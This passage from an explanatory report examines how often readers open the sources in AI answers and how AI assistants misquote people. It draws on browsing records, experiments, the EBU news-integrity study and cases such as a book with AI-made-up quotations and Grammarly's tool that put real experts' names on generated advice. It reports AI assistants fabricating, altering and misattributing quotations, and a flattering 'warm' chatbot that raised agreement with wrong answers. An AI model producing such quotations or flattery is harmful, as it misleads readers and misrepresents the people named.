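In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested how source and confidence indicators affect trust among 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot's reply for at least 30 seconds. The reply explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a simple physics problem or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct reply and others saw a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day or a starting dose five times too high. Each screenshot showed source icons, a confidence label,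 a confidence percentage or nothing below the reply. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether it had been right, and rated it again.

Before participants learned which replies were correct, the type of indicator explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. Participants trusted replies with source icons slightly more than those with confidence percentages, but often trusted replies with indicators no more than replies without them. They also had trouble telling correct replies from wrong ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 respectively on a five-point scale. Once they knew which replies were correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, and correctness explained almost half of the variation.

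The source icon's influence was bound to fade once readers learned that an answer was wrong, because they no longer needed the icon to judge it. The fading is therefore not very reassuring. Outside an experiment, readers mostly have to act on a first impression, and Warren and colleagues found small effects at that stage.

The experiment may also have understated the effect of sources. Participants saw only one reply, in a screenshot, so they could not open the icons, and they had no decision to make. The researchers acknowledge that people may have had little reason to engage with the indicators.

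Before the experiment, the team surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said that they never verified a chatbot's answers, and 14 said that they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources that the AI provided. But respondents were close to neutral on the statement "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise", with an average of 3.1 out of 5. About 39% said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. These answers describe what people believe they do, and the participants in the experiments with links looked at them less than such answers might suggest. (Records of ordinary browsing, which the next section covers, are a better test.)

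Interviews with eight AI users help explain how an unopened link might raise trust. One said a link makes it seem as if "they actually went in and did research". If readers see a link as a sign of effort, as employers on Freelancer.com saw a tailored proposal, they may credit the AI with work they have not seen. Another interviewee said she would click on a source, but probably not in a rush.

### Why the results differ

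The findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Li and Aral's trust score includes whether an answer is complete, and an answer with references is more complete than one without, even if it is wrong. Readers may also reasonably prefer an answer they could check. They can make either judgement without believing the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose between Theta's answer and the alternative, so anything they learned from a source could change their choice.

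The quality of the links also matters, because a page with accurate population figures can correct a wrong answer about Brazil, but a broken or irrelevant link cannot. Kim and colleagues warn that junk links might do harm by making a reply look more trustworthy. In their own study, participants who did not open the links did no worse when the AI's answer was wrong than people who saw no links, which is slightly reassuring. But those links were real, and even an unopened list of addresses can hint at what the sources contain. None of these experiments gave readers invented sources and then recorded whether they adopted a wrong answer, so none tested the strongest version of the claim.

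Readers also need a reason and enough time to check sources. Before their main online experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work through questions with ChatGPT in video calls of about an hour. When sources were available, they checked them 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The higher figure doesn't show how often people normally check, because these participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher and, in the second half, had examples of prompts that asked for sources. But it does show how much the setting matters. Li and Aral's participants, by contrast, took a median of about 11 minutes to get through nine answers and all the rating questions, and had nothing to gain from being right.

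Taken together, the results suggest that a link nobody opens probably raises trust slightly, and that its quality makes little difference because readers cannot see it. Opening a real source can help a reader reject a wrong answer, so the claim that citations raise trust whether or not they are good is too broad.

### When a source seems to back a wrong answer

Opening a source helps only if the reader can tell when it doesn't support the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer and citations from an AI system called CORA. They had to look at the sources and judge whether each one supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. With CORA's help, their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

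What they made of the sources went with large differences in what they did next:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. Relying on apparent support was still reasonable, because it served them well on most questions. CORA was right 93% of the time on questions where most of the physicians who rated the sources saw support, compared with 66% on the others.

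The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and the sources may not have caused the difference. The physicians were told to judge the sources separately from the answer, but those already convinced by CORA's answer may still have judged its sources generously. Chanda and colleagues also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so they cannot say how many physicians would have deferred to the answer alone.

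A councillor who opened the bus-lane minutes with the summary in mind could read past the shop owner's "might" in the same way.

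## How often readers check the sources

The dermatologists who used CORA had to look at its sources before they chose an answer. Nobody tells people who read AI answers at home or at work to do this, and the available records suggest that they rarely open the links.

### Clicks in ordinary browsing

The best evidence comes from 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI Overview. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of their visits to pages that had one.

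Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) and Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues' *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) both report this figure. The panel, month and number of searches are identical, so the two publications describe the same study.

The researchers could see which addresses people visited but not what was on their screens. They therefore reran every search in April, saved the first three links in each overview, and counted a click if the person's next page matched one of them. This method misses clicks on later links, and most overviews cited at least three sources. It also misses clicks on links that had disappeared from the overview by April. But it can also overcount, because the researchers credited the overview with any click on a link that also appeared among the ordinary results. The true rate could be somewhat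 above or below 1%. The figure probably rests on only one or two hundred clicks, too few to show which subjects lead people to check the sources.

Clicks on an overview's sources also don't measure how often readers verify it, because someone who doubts it may scroll down to the ordinary results, search again or go to a site they already trust. On pages with an overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and left the browser for at least five seconds on 26%. On roughly two thirds of visits, they went to another Google search or some other site, and some may have been checking. Others may never have read the overview. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of adults said they ever read such summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure.

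Still, people generally explored less after seeing an overview. On pages without one, people clicked a result on 15% of visits and left the browser on 16%. Overviews appear more often for long searches and questions, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the form of the search and each person's habits. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether overviews caused it.

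A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Journal that the Pew study used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic" (*Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*). The article also objects that the study covered a minute share of all Google searches, but that share hardly affects a sample's precision, which depends on the sample's size and how researchers chose it. It also points out that overviews change from month to month and even from browser to browser, which is a real weakness of the April reruns.

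Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* says that the total number of clicks from its search engine to websites was "relatively stable", a phrase that Google did not explain, as Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* pointed out. That total could hold steady even if hardly anyone clicked the sources in AI overviews, so it doesn't show how often readers check them. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has also said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone takes a quick fact from a page and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. If Reid is right, some of the lost clicks may have been checks, because a reader who opens a source to check one sentence and then goes back also makes a bounce click.

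### What people say they do

People report checking sources far more often than they are observed to. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the United States. Of those who had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked its links, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never.

The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford, considers these answers broadly in line with Pew's browsing data, but that is hard to accept. If the third of respondents who said "often" clicked through from only one AI answer in five, and saw as many AI answers as everyone else, they alone would click through from nearly 7% of all answers. Respondents may have been thinking of every link on the page, but then everyone else would have to click very little for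 the total to stay near the 9% in Pew's records. Faulty memory and the wish to seem careful are more likely explanations, and the Reuters Institute itself warns of both.

In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. The chatbot figure is low mostly because few people get news from chatbots. Among those who do, 42% said they always or often clicked through, as Press Gazette reported. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a British study by the polling company Ipsos, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked links.

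Readers also click on sources for reasons other than checking them. About half of the chatbot users who clicked through to news sources said they wanted more detail, though they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify something. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. One would expect the reverse if people clicked mainly out of suspicion. The Reuters Institute suggests that people who trust an answer click to read further, or that people who click come to trust the answers because the sources support them.

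### Checking under observation

Even people asked to judge an answer often don't open its sources. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to question nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The instructions did not mention references. Hover and click rates were both highest on ChatGPT, where students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%.

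In a separate analysis, Ouyang and Narechania scored 1,517 references from the same nine systems for qualities such as timeliness, relevance and accuracy. ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average, 15.5 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan had the lowest, 11.7. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with Qwen, whose references scored lowest for accuracy. Twelve students are too few to estimate a rate for other readers, and cursor position is a poor measure of what someone is reading. But the result agrees with the low hover rates in Ding and colleagues' much larger experiment.

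Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran a larger study, *The Decision to Verify*, in which 199 people decided whether to believe a chatbot's answers to six multiple-choice questions. Three of the six answers were right, and all of them included working links. Participants could also click a button beside each answer to search Google, or use any other source they liked. A browser extension recorded every page they visited.

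On all six questions, 82 participants consulted websites other than AI tools, while 63 never did and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Yet when Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of these people may have checked with another AI tool, but many seem to have been following a habit that they described as a judgement about each answer.

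The chatbot's links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited, or about 20 page visits across 1,194 answers. People who wanted to check an answer used a search engine. Readers can therefore do a good deal of checking while rarely clicking citations, and the 1% in Pew's records is compatible with that. But because a search engine finds pages on the same topic, it can show that a fact is wrong but is much less likely to show that an answer has misreported its own source.

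Participants were no more likely to visit other websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They visited them more often if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less often if they trusted chatbots. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an existing attitude, but they measured it after the task. Participants who checked would have caught some of the wrong answers, which could have lowered their trust and may partly explain the link.

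Half of the participants used a "warm" chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth did not change how often people checked the sources, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. The evidence for this effect is modest, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included the chatbot's right answers, and warmth did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

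Visiting more websites did not make participants more accurate either, partly because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict. One question was which non-primates were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a later study of elephants became more famous, and many pages call elephants the first. The sample is also unusual, since most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software.

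### How reviewers check citations

For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 academic reviewers in computer science and surveyed 203 more. Reviewers rated citations as important, but few said they checked nearly all citations to unfamiliar work, even though their role is to examine other people's claims. They paid most attention to citations for methods and comparisons and less to those for background. One interviewee said a paper might have a hundred citations, of which "three to five papers" really mattered to it.

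These are self-reports from the roughly 3% of invited researchers who completed the survey, and people who care about citations were probably more likely to respond. Researchers may check sources even less often than they reported, and the reviewers' answers in *GhostCite* also suggest this.

The survey is more useful on what makes checking hard:

| Obstacle | Reviewers who named it |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 88% |
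| Finding the exact statement in the source | 63% |
| Mental effort | 47% |
| Unfamiliar field | 43% |
| No access to the cited paper | 40% |
| Unclear why the author chose the citation | 37% |

A link takes the reader to a document, but the reader must still find the supporting passage and understand it. When Fang and colleagues asked what tools would help, 72 of the 203 reviewers wanted one that located the supporting passage, while only 15 wanted one that checked whether the cited work exists.

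### When a check is worth making

A reader who checked every link would get little else done, so a low rate of checking is not foolish in itself. A check is worth making if

P(wrong) × P(the check reveals it) × loss from acting on the error > cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes three minutes, one answer in ten is wrong, and opening the source exposes half of the errors. Checking is then worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer would waste more than an hour of the reader's time. Few people lose an hour by misjudging when an awards ceremony will end, but a wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug could do far more harm than that.

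In written comments to the Reuters Institute, many people described an AI answer as a first pass that they would confirm elsewhere if it concerned health or politics. Warren and colleagues' respondents said much the same. None of the behavioural studies here tests whether people do this. Pew's records contain too few clicks to tell, and Yazan and colleagues paid the same small amount for every question, so the stakes did not vary.

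The rule also requires readers to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, but participants in Yazan and colleagues' study did not focus their checks on the wrong answers. Reviewers also skip citations when the surrounding argument seems reasonable or matches what they already know.

Prior knowledge can help or mislead readers. Reviewers told Fang and colleagues that they depended on prior knowledge, and one said that without it "90% of the citations can't be verified". But in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. Average familiarity was about 2 on a seven-point scale, so the finding concerns people who knew a little. They may have recognised a well-known wrong answer, such as the elephants, and mistaken recognition for knowledge.

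The rule counts only the reader's own loss, so the councillor has little reason to check a summary whose errors would mainly harm the shop owner.

### Leaving the checking to others

A reader might reasonably skip checking a source if other people will check it. If each of n readers independently checks with probability p, the chance that at least one of them checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is about 95% for a text with 300 readers. Popular texts could therefore receive plenty of scrutiny even though very few of their readers check the sources.

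However, opening a source protects others only if the reader notices the error and reports it. The last column of the table assumes that one check in ten gets that far:

| Readers | Chance that someone opens the source | Chance that someone reports the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 11% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If one reader in a hundred checks the sources, the first report of an error would come on average from the hundredth reader, even if every check led to an immediate report. The author or publisher would then have to correct the text, and earlier readers would have to hear about the correction.

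The formula also assumes that readers decide independently. Suppose half of all texts look suspicious enough for 2% of readers to check them, while the other half look so plausible that nobody does. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 300 readers checks a randomly chosen text falls from 95% to about 50%. Readers also lower p when they skip a check because they expect someone else to do it.

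In scholarly publishing, authors, reviewers and readers may each leave the checking of citations to someone else. One reviewer told Fang and colleagues that checking the literature was "primarily the author's responsibility". But authors may copy a citation from an earlier paper without reading the original, and readers may assume that the reviewers checked it. Fang and colleagues examined the reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences and found that only one set explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up citations.

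Fang and colleagues recount the best-known failure to check a source. In 1980, a short letter in a medical journal reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. Scholars have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. An analysis published in 2017 found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The letter was real, relevant and quick to read, and a large professional audience had decades to point out the missing context.

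A misreading of a source may persist even after a public correction. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance", and the designer Donald Norman popularised it in a different sense. Norman later published a correction, but other authors went on repeating the misinterpretation.

Other people who check sources are more likely to catch invented references, as happened with the retracted education editorial, than missing qualifications. A missing qualification takes longer to find and is easier to defend as a matter of wording.

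When one reader finds an error in an AI answer, this often does not protect other readers, because they may see a different version. Search Engine Journal asked Google the same question in two browsers and got different overviews with different links. An AI company can use complaints and audits to reduce recurring faults in later answers, but this does not correct an answer that someone has already acted on.

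If the council publishes its summary and a dozen councillors each have a 1% chance of checking it against the minutes, the chance that at least one of them does is 11%. The shop owner may also read the summary, and she would recognise the mistake without opening the minutes. If a councillor instead asks a chatbot for a private summary of the same minutes, nobody else will see the sentence about the shop owner, so the chance that anyone checks it is 1%.

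## Named voices in AI text: quotations, bylines and borrowed identities

The council's summary names the shop owner, who might read it and correct it. Naming a person therefore makes a text accountable in a way that a link does not, but how accountable depends on what the text attributes to that person.

### What each form promises

Text in quotation marks should be the speaker's exact words, while a paraphrase should convey the speaker's meaning accurately in someone else's words. A byline means that someone takes responsibility for the text, including its errors. A simulated persona, such as a chatbot that gives advice in the manner of a famous novelist, only has to resemble the person it imitates.

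Readers need different evidence to check a quotation, a paraphrase, a byline and a persona. If the council's summary had put "I back the bus lane" in quotation marks, a councillor could have searched the minutes for those words and found them missing. The summary paraphrased her instead, so the councillor would have to read her remarks and decide whether "backs" describes them fairly. Checking a byline means finding the author and getting a reply. A persona is the hardest to check, because there is no original statement to compare it with.

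### How often AI assistants misquote

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, counted misquotations separately in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of how AI assistants handle news. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", came from audience searches, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists at the broadcasters then judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

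An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind.

| | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with any significant issue | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Answers with a significant sourcing issue | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Number of answers with direct quotations | 1,053 | 262 | 190 | 290 | 311 |
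| Of these, significant quotation issue | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Of these, lesser quotation issue | 28% | 25% | 23% | 36% | 26% |

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. The other three assistants together had a rate of 18%. The study also counted having no links at all as a sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. The 31% therefore can't be compared with the rates at which cited pages fail to support a statement.

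The 12% is a share of answers, so an answer with three quotations counts once even if only one is wrong. The error rate per quotation must be lower. If every answer had two quotations, each with the same independent chance q of a significant error, then 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.12, and q would be about 6%. But the 12% leaves out lesser errors. The journalists judged the quotations free of problems in only 55% of the answers that contained quotations.

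When the assistants got quotations wrong, they often had a good source. Of the 128 answers with a significant quotation issue, 87 had such an issue where the assistant cited content from the broadcaster whose journalist was judging the answer.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because when the study came out, the EBU (2025) and its members were pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism. The assistants' names were hidden from the journalists, so they could not favour one assistant over another, but they could still have judged all of them too harshly. Project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had rated significant, which was more likely to catch false alarms than missed errors.

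Only the BBC had an earlier round to compare, with answers from December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237). A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test had also changed. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and its questions were more likely to be about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. The share with significant accuracy issues, which include misquotation, fell from 31% to 25%, but this could be due to chance. The comparison has no separate figure for quotations.

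The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's answers in the study, with a version of GPT-5. The study's percentages describe the products of mid-2025, and later versions may make the same kinds of error at different rates.

### Four kinds of quotation error

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, divides quotation errors into four classes:

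| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Nobody appears to have said it | Gemini quoted a description of Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", which is not in the source it cited |
| Altered | The speaker said something similar | Perplexity quoted a statement that EU membership criteria "remain unmet", where the European Parliament's words were "not up for negotiation" |
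| Wrong speaker | The words belong to someone else, or the description of the speaker misleads | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", which his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said |
| Poorly marked | Readers cannot tell quotation from paraphrase | Perplexity left out the quotation marks |

Readers can quickly detect an altered quotation by searching the source for the exact words. The same search would find "balanced and fair" and seem to confirm the quotation, although Zelensky was not the speaker. When the quotation marks are missing, readers don't know there are exact words to look for.

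A fabricated quotation can take the longest to confirm, because its absence from the cited page does not prove that nobody said it. A checker has to search elsewhere and eventually give up. The BBC's journalists wrote only that two such quotations "appear to be made up".

The description of a speaker can mislead even when the quotation is accurate. In an answer about why Zelensky doesn't wear suits, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. Readers might have weighed the remark differently had they known.

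### An altered quotation, word by word

The BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", the answer included a sentence from Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, with a citation to a BBC article. The article does quote her, but in different words:

| Graham, as the BBC quoted her | Graham, as Perplexity quoted her |
|---|---|
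| "The bottom line is that" | (left out) |
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "of up to £8,000" | "of up to £8,000" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

The speaker, the subject and the sum of money are correct, which are the details a hurried reader would look for in the article. Almost everything else is a near-synonym of the original wording, so the sentence would be a passable paraphrase without the quotation marks.

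Some of the substitutions still matter. Calling the cuts "savage" accuses the employer of cruelty, while "drastic" describes only their size. "Mitigation" could include a slower timetable or a move to another job, but "compensation" suggests money, so a council negotiator who relied on Perplexity's version might think Graham was asking for a payment. She also sounds different, because "can't afford" and "savage pay cuts" are the language of a union leader on a picket line, while "drastic pay reductions" could come from a personnel department. The council's summary similarly turned the shop owner's fear into "concerns about trade".

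An LLM can misquote an article even when the article is in its input. It can copy a sentence exactly, but it generates text piece by piece, and an opening quotation mark doesn't force it to copy the words that follow. A person who types a quotation from an article usually knows whether they are copying or rewording, and readers assume that someone made that choice deliberately.

### Paraphrases that change who is speaking

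A paraphrase can also repeat a person's opinion without attributing it to them. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was a Czech Radio interview in which the politician Alexandr Vondra was giving his own view.

Other answers attributed opinions to the news organisations that had reported them. Gemini attributed to the Belgian broadcaster VRT the view that the AI revolution would not have taken place without Nvidia, but VRT was quoting Tom Simonts, a financial economist. Gemini also listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, though SVT had only reported the criticism.

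Small changes in wording were also misleading. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Lack of preparation is a more personal criticism, because a young politician can do little about inexperience except wait. Checking quotations would not have caught this error, because ChatGPT paraphrased the source.

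Of the answers that used a participating broadcaster's content as a source, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, including misquotation. Gemini also often wrote "according to" a broadcaster with no link, or with a link to a different organisation. The journalists found such incorrect or uncheckable claims in 54% of Gemini's answers, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. This is probably because the prompts asked for the broadcaster's reporting, and Gemini named the broadcaster without providing its reporting. Ordinary users seldom phrase questions that way, so the rate outside the study may be lower.

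The broadcasters worry that they will be blamed for AI systems' mistakes. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, so the figure is only a rough guide. But if they do react this way, the organisation named in a false attribution takes some of the blame, and the company that runs the AI system has less reason to prevent such errors.

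### A byline and the quotations beneath it

Unlike AI assistants' answers, many texts written with AI help have a human author. Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, in May 2026. Five days later, Ben Mullin of the *New York Times* asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days after that, the newspaper reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI.

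Rosenbaum (2026) reports in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotations did not hold up, though AI may not have invented all of them from nothing. He writes that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that it "fixed" some quotations. One was a remark attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she had never made. Rosenbaum is defending his reputation, so his explanation of how the errors arose deserves some caution, but he has little reason to exaggerate their number.

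The book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and its acknowledgements disclosed the use of AI. Rosenbaum says the editing caught the clumsy errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some that read smoothly.

An example shows why this would happen. Suppose a book's draft has 60 clumsy false quotations and 40 plausible ones, and editors catch 95% of the clumsy ones and 25% of the plausible ones. That leaves three clumsy quotations and 30 plausible ones. Editing has removed two thirds of the false quotations, but the plausible share has risen from 40% to 91%. Readers of the finished book therefore see fewer false quotations than the editors did, but are much less likely to recognise any one of them.

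Rosenbaum's byline was useful after publication because Mullin knew from it whom to ask. Rosenbaum accepted responsibility, corrected the Swisher quotation in a new edition and checked the new wording with Swisher. Nobody could check a quotation with the anonymous researcher without first learning who that was. Invented quotations are harder to disprove when the speaker is unnamed, since no particular person can deny having said the words. One of Perplexity's apparently invented quotations about the Birmingham strike was attributed to an unnamed council spokesperson.

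In the same article, Rosenbaum writes that he asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and he prints the reply with the credit "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The quotation may be exact, but it can still mislead readers about who is speaking, because a chatbot's output is not a statement of company policy.

### Borrowed names

Grammarly, a writing assistant, introduced a tool called Expert Review for paying customers in August 2025. According to the journalist Julia Angwin's complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the tool displayed messages that it was "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from" particular people. Angwin's name appeared with a summary of her career. Short comments under her name, such as "Lead with personal stake", appeared next to passages of the user's text. A user who clicked on a comment saw a longer suggestion "inspired" by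 her and could insert an example into the text.

Angwin had not written any of it, and the complaint alleges that Grammarly never asked her or hundreds of others for permission. The experts included Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Swisher. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reported that some were dead and that none of the people listed appeared to have given permission.

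A comment with an expert's name on it, placed beside a specific sentence, looks like an editor's note in the margin, even though "inspired by" implies very little if taken literally. According to the complaint, Superhuman, Grammarly's owner, designed the tool to give the impression that the experts were at least associated with the comments. The comments may not even have resembled the advice the experts would give. Software inferred from Angwin's published work what she would advise, and she might have disagreed. Users could not look up her actual view because she had never commented on their text.

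Angwin learned about the tool on 9 March 2026 from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, and sued two days later. Superhuman withdrew the tool and admitted that it "fell short", according to The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit*. The proposed class action is before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court in Manhattan. Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), lists coverage of the filing but none of a ruling or settlement. Superhuman can still contest Angwin's allegations.

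The lawsuit relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names. New York has had such a law since 1909. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes Angwin, who considers the law well suited to the new problem and says at least 25 states have similar statutes. Her argument would apply even if every comment had been exactly what she would have written, because the wrong is using her name without consent. The law is therefore less useful against distortion. It covers advertising and trade, so the shop owner probably could not use it against a council that had misreported her in a public summary.

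### Invented people

A company that uses a real person's name risks a complaint from that person, which it can avoid by inventing a name. In August 2025, Press Gazette reported that *Wired*, *Business Insider* and other publications had removed articles by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard, who did not seem to exist. Her *Wired* article, about couples who marry inside video games, quoted a wedding officiant whom Press Gazette could not trace either.

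The suspicion began when an editor received a pitch from Blanchard about a town in Colorado and could find no sign that the town was real. Readers were in a worse position because the full name, the quotations from named people and the reputation of a well-known magazine all depended on the same unverified writer.

The false byline also left readers with no author to hold to account. Rosenbaum had to explain himself in public, and his reputation suffered somewhat, but Blanchard could disappear, so the magazines had to answer for the articles.

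### Whether named voices change readers' trust

Quotations can make a text more credible before anyone checks them. In *Effect of Source Attribution on Perception of Online News Stories* (1998), Sundar had 48 people read three online news stories with quotations and three without. They rated stories with quotations as more credible and better in quality than the same stories without them. This was a reasonable reaction in 1998, when a quotation usually meant that a reporter had spoken to somebody or read their words. The experiment did not compare exact quotations with altered ones, so it does not show whether altering them would have changed the ratings.

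Research on bylines has mostly compared human authors with software. *Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020) combined 12 studies with 4,473 participants. Readers found articles by people and by software about equally credible. In the experiments, however, participants rated articles higher for credibility, quality and readability when told that a human had written them, whether or not this was true. All 12 studies predate ChatGPT, and much of the automated news then came from templates that software filled with sports scores or company results. The preference for human authors may be stronger or weaker now that AI systems write fluently on any subject.

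"A human wrote this" is a weaker claim than "Julia Angwin wrote this", because a known expert also has a reputation. Petty and colleagues found that reputation influences people most when the issue will not affect them. The chatbot users in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* were warier of answers that appealed to research or experts, but a single admired name may have a different effect.

These studies provide only thin evidence on the main question here, whether readers rely on named voices in AI text. Sundar, and Graefe and Bohlken, report ratings, which can change differently from behaviour, as Kim and colleagues found with links. None of the studies gave readers a false quotation from a real person and recorded whether they acted on it. Quotation marks and a trusted name probably make an AI answer somewhat more persuasive, but we don't know from this work how much they affect what people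 do.

### Misquotation before AI

People misquoted one another long before LLMs existed, and the law has tolerated much of it. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations in a magazine profile that he said were false. The US Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words counts as a knowing falsehood in libel law only if the change materially alters the meaning. By that standard, replacing "savage" with "drastic" might well be harmless, but replacing "mitigation" with "compensation" would be debatable.

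Some of the AI assistants' errors also originated in text written by people. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as condemning a "stupid trade war", but he had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that word. Radio-Canada's journalist thought ChatGPT had probably picked up the phrase from these reports and extended the quotation marks to include "trade war".

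The EBU study had no comparison group of human-written articles, so its 12% figure is not evidence that AI assistants misquote people more often than journalists do. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations occasionally make such errors.

The scale of AI use is a stronger reason for concern. The 128 answers with significant quotation errors were 4.7% of all the answers in the study, including those with no quotations. At that rate, a million similar questions would produce about 47,000 answers with a materially misleading quotation. Even a system that misquoted less often than a careful reporter could produce more misquotations than any newsroom, because it answers so many questions.

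Errors are harder to notice in fluent text. A reporter who misremembers an interview may leave a gap or an awkward phrase that prompts an editor to ask for the notes. Perplexity's version of Graham's sentence reads more smoothly than the original and links to the right article. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, so ordinary readers are unlikely to do this.

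Misquotations are also harder to correct in a chatbot's private reply. Most newspapers have a procedure for correcting them, and Mullin could ask about the quotations in *The Future of Truth* because the book was published. Swisher would never have seen the same false remark in a private reply.

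## What happens when readers are told that AI was involved

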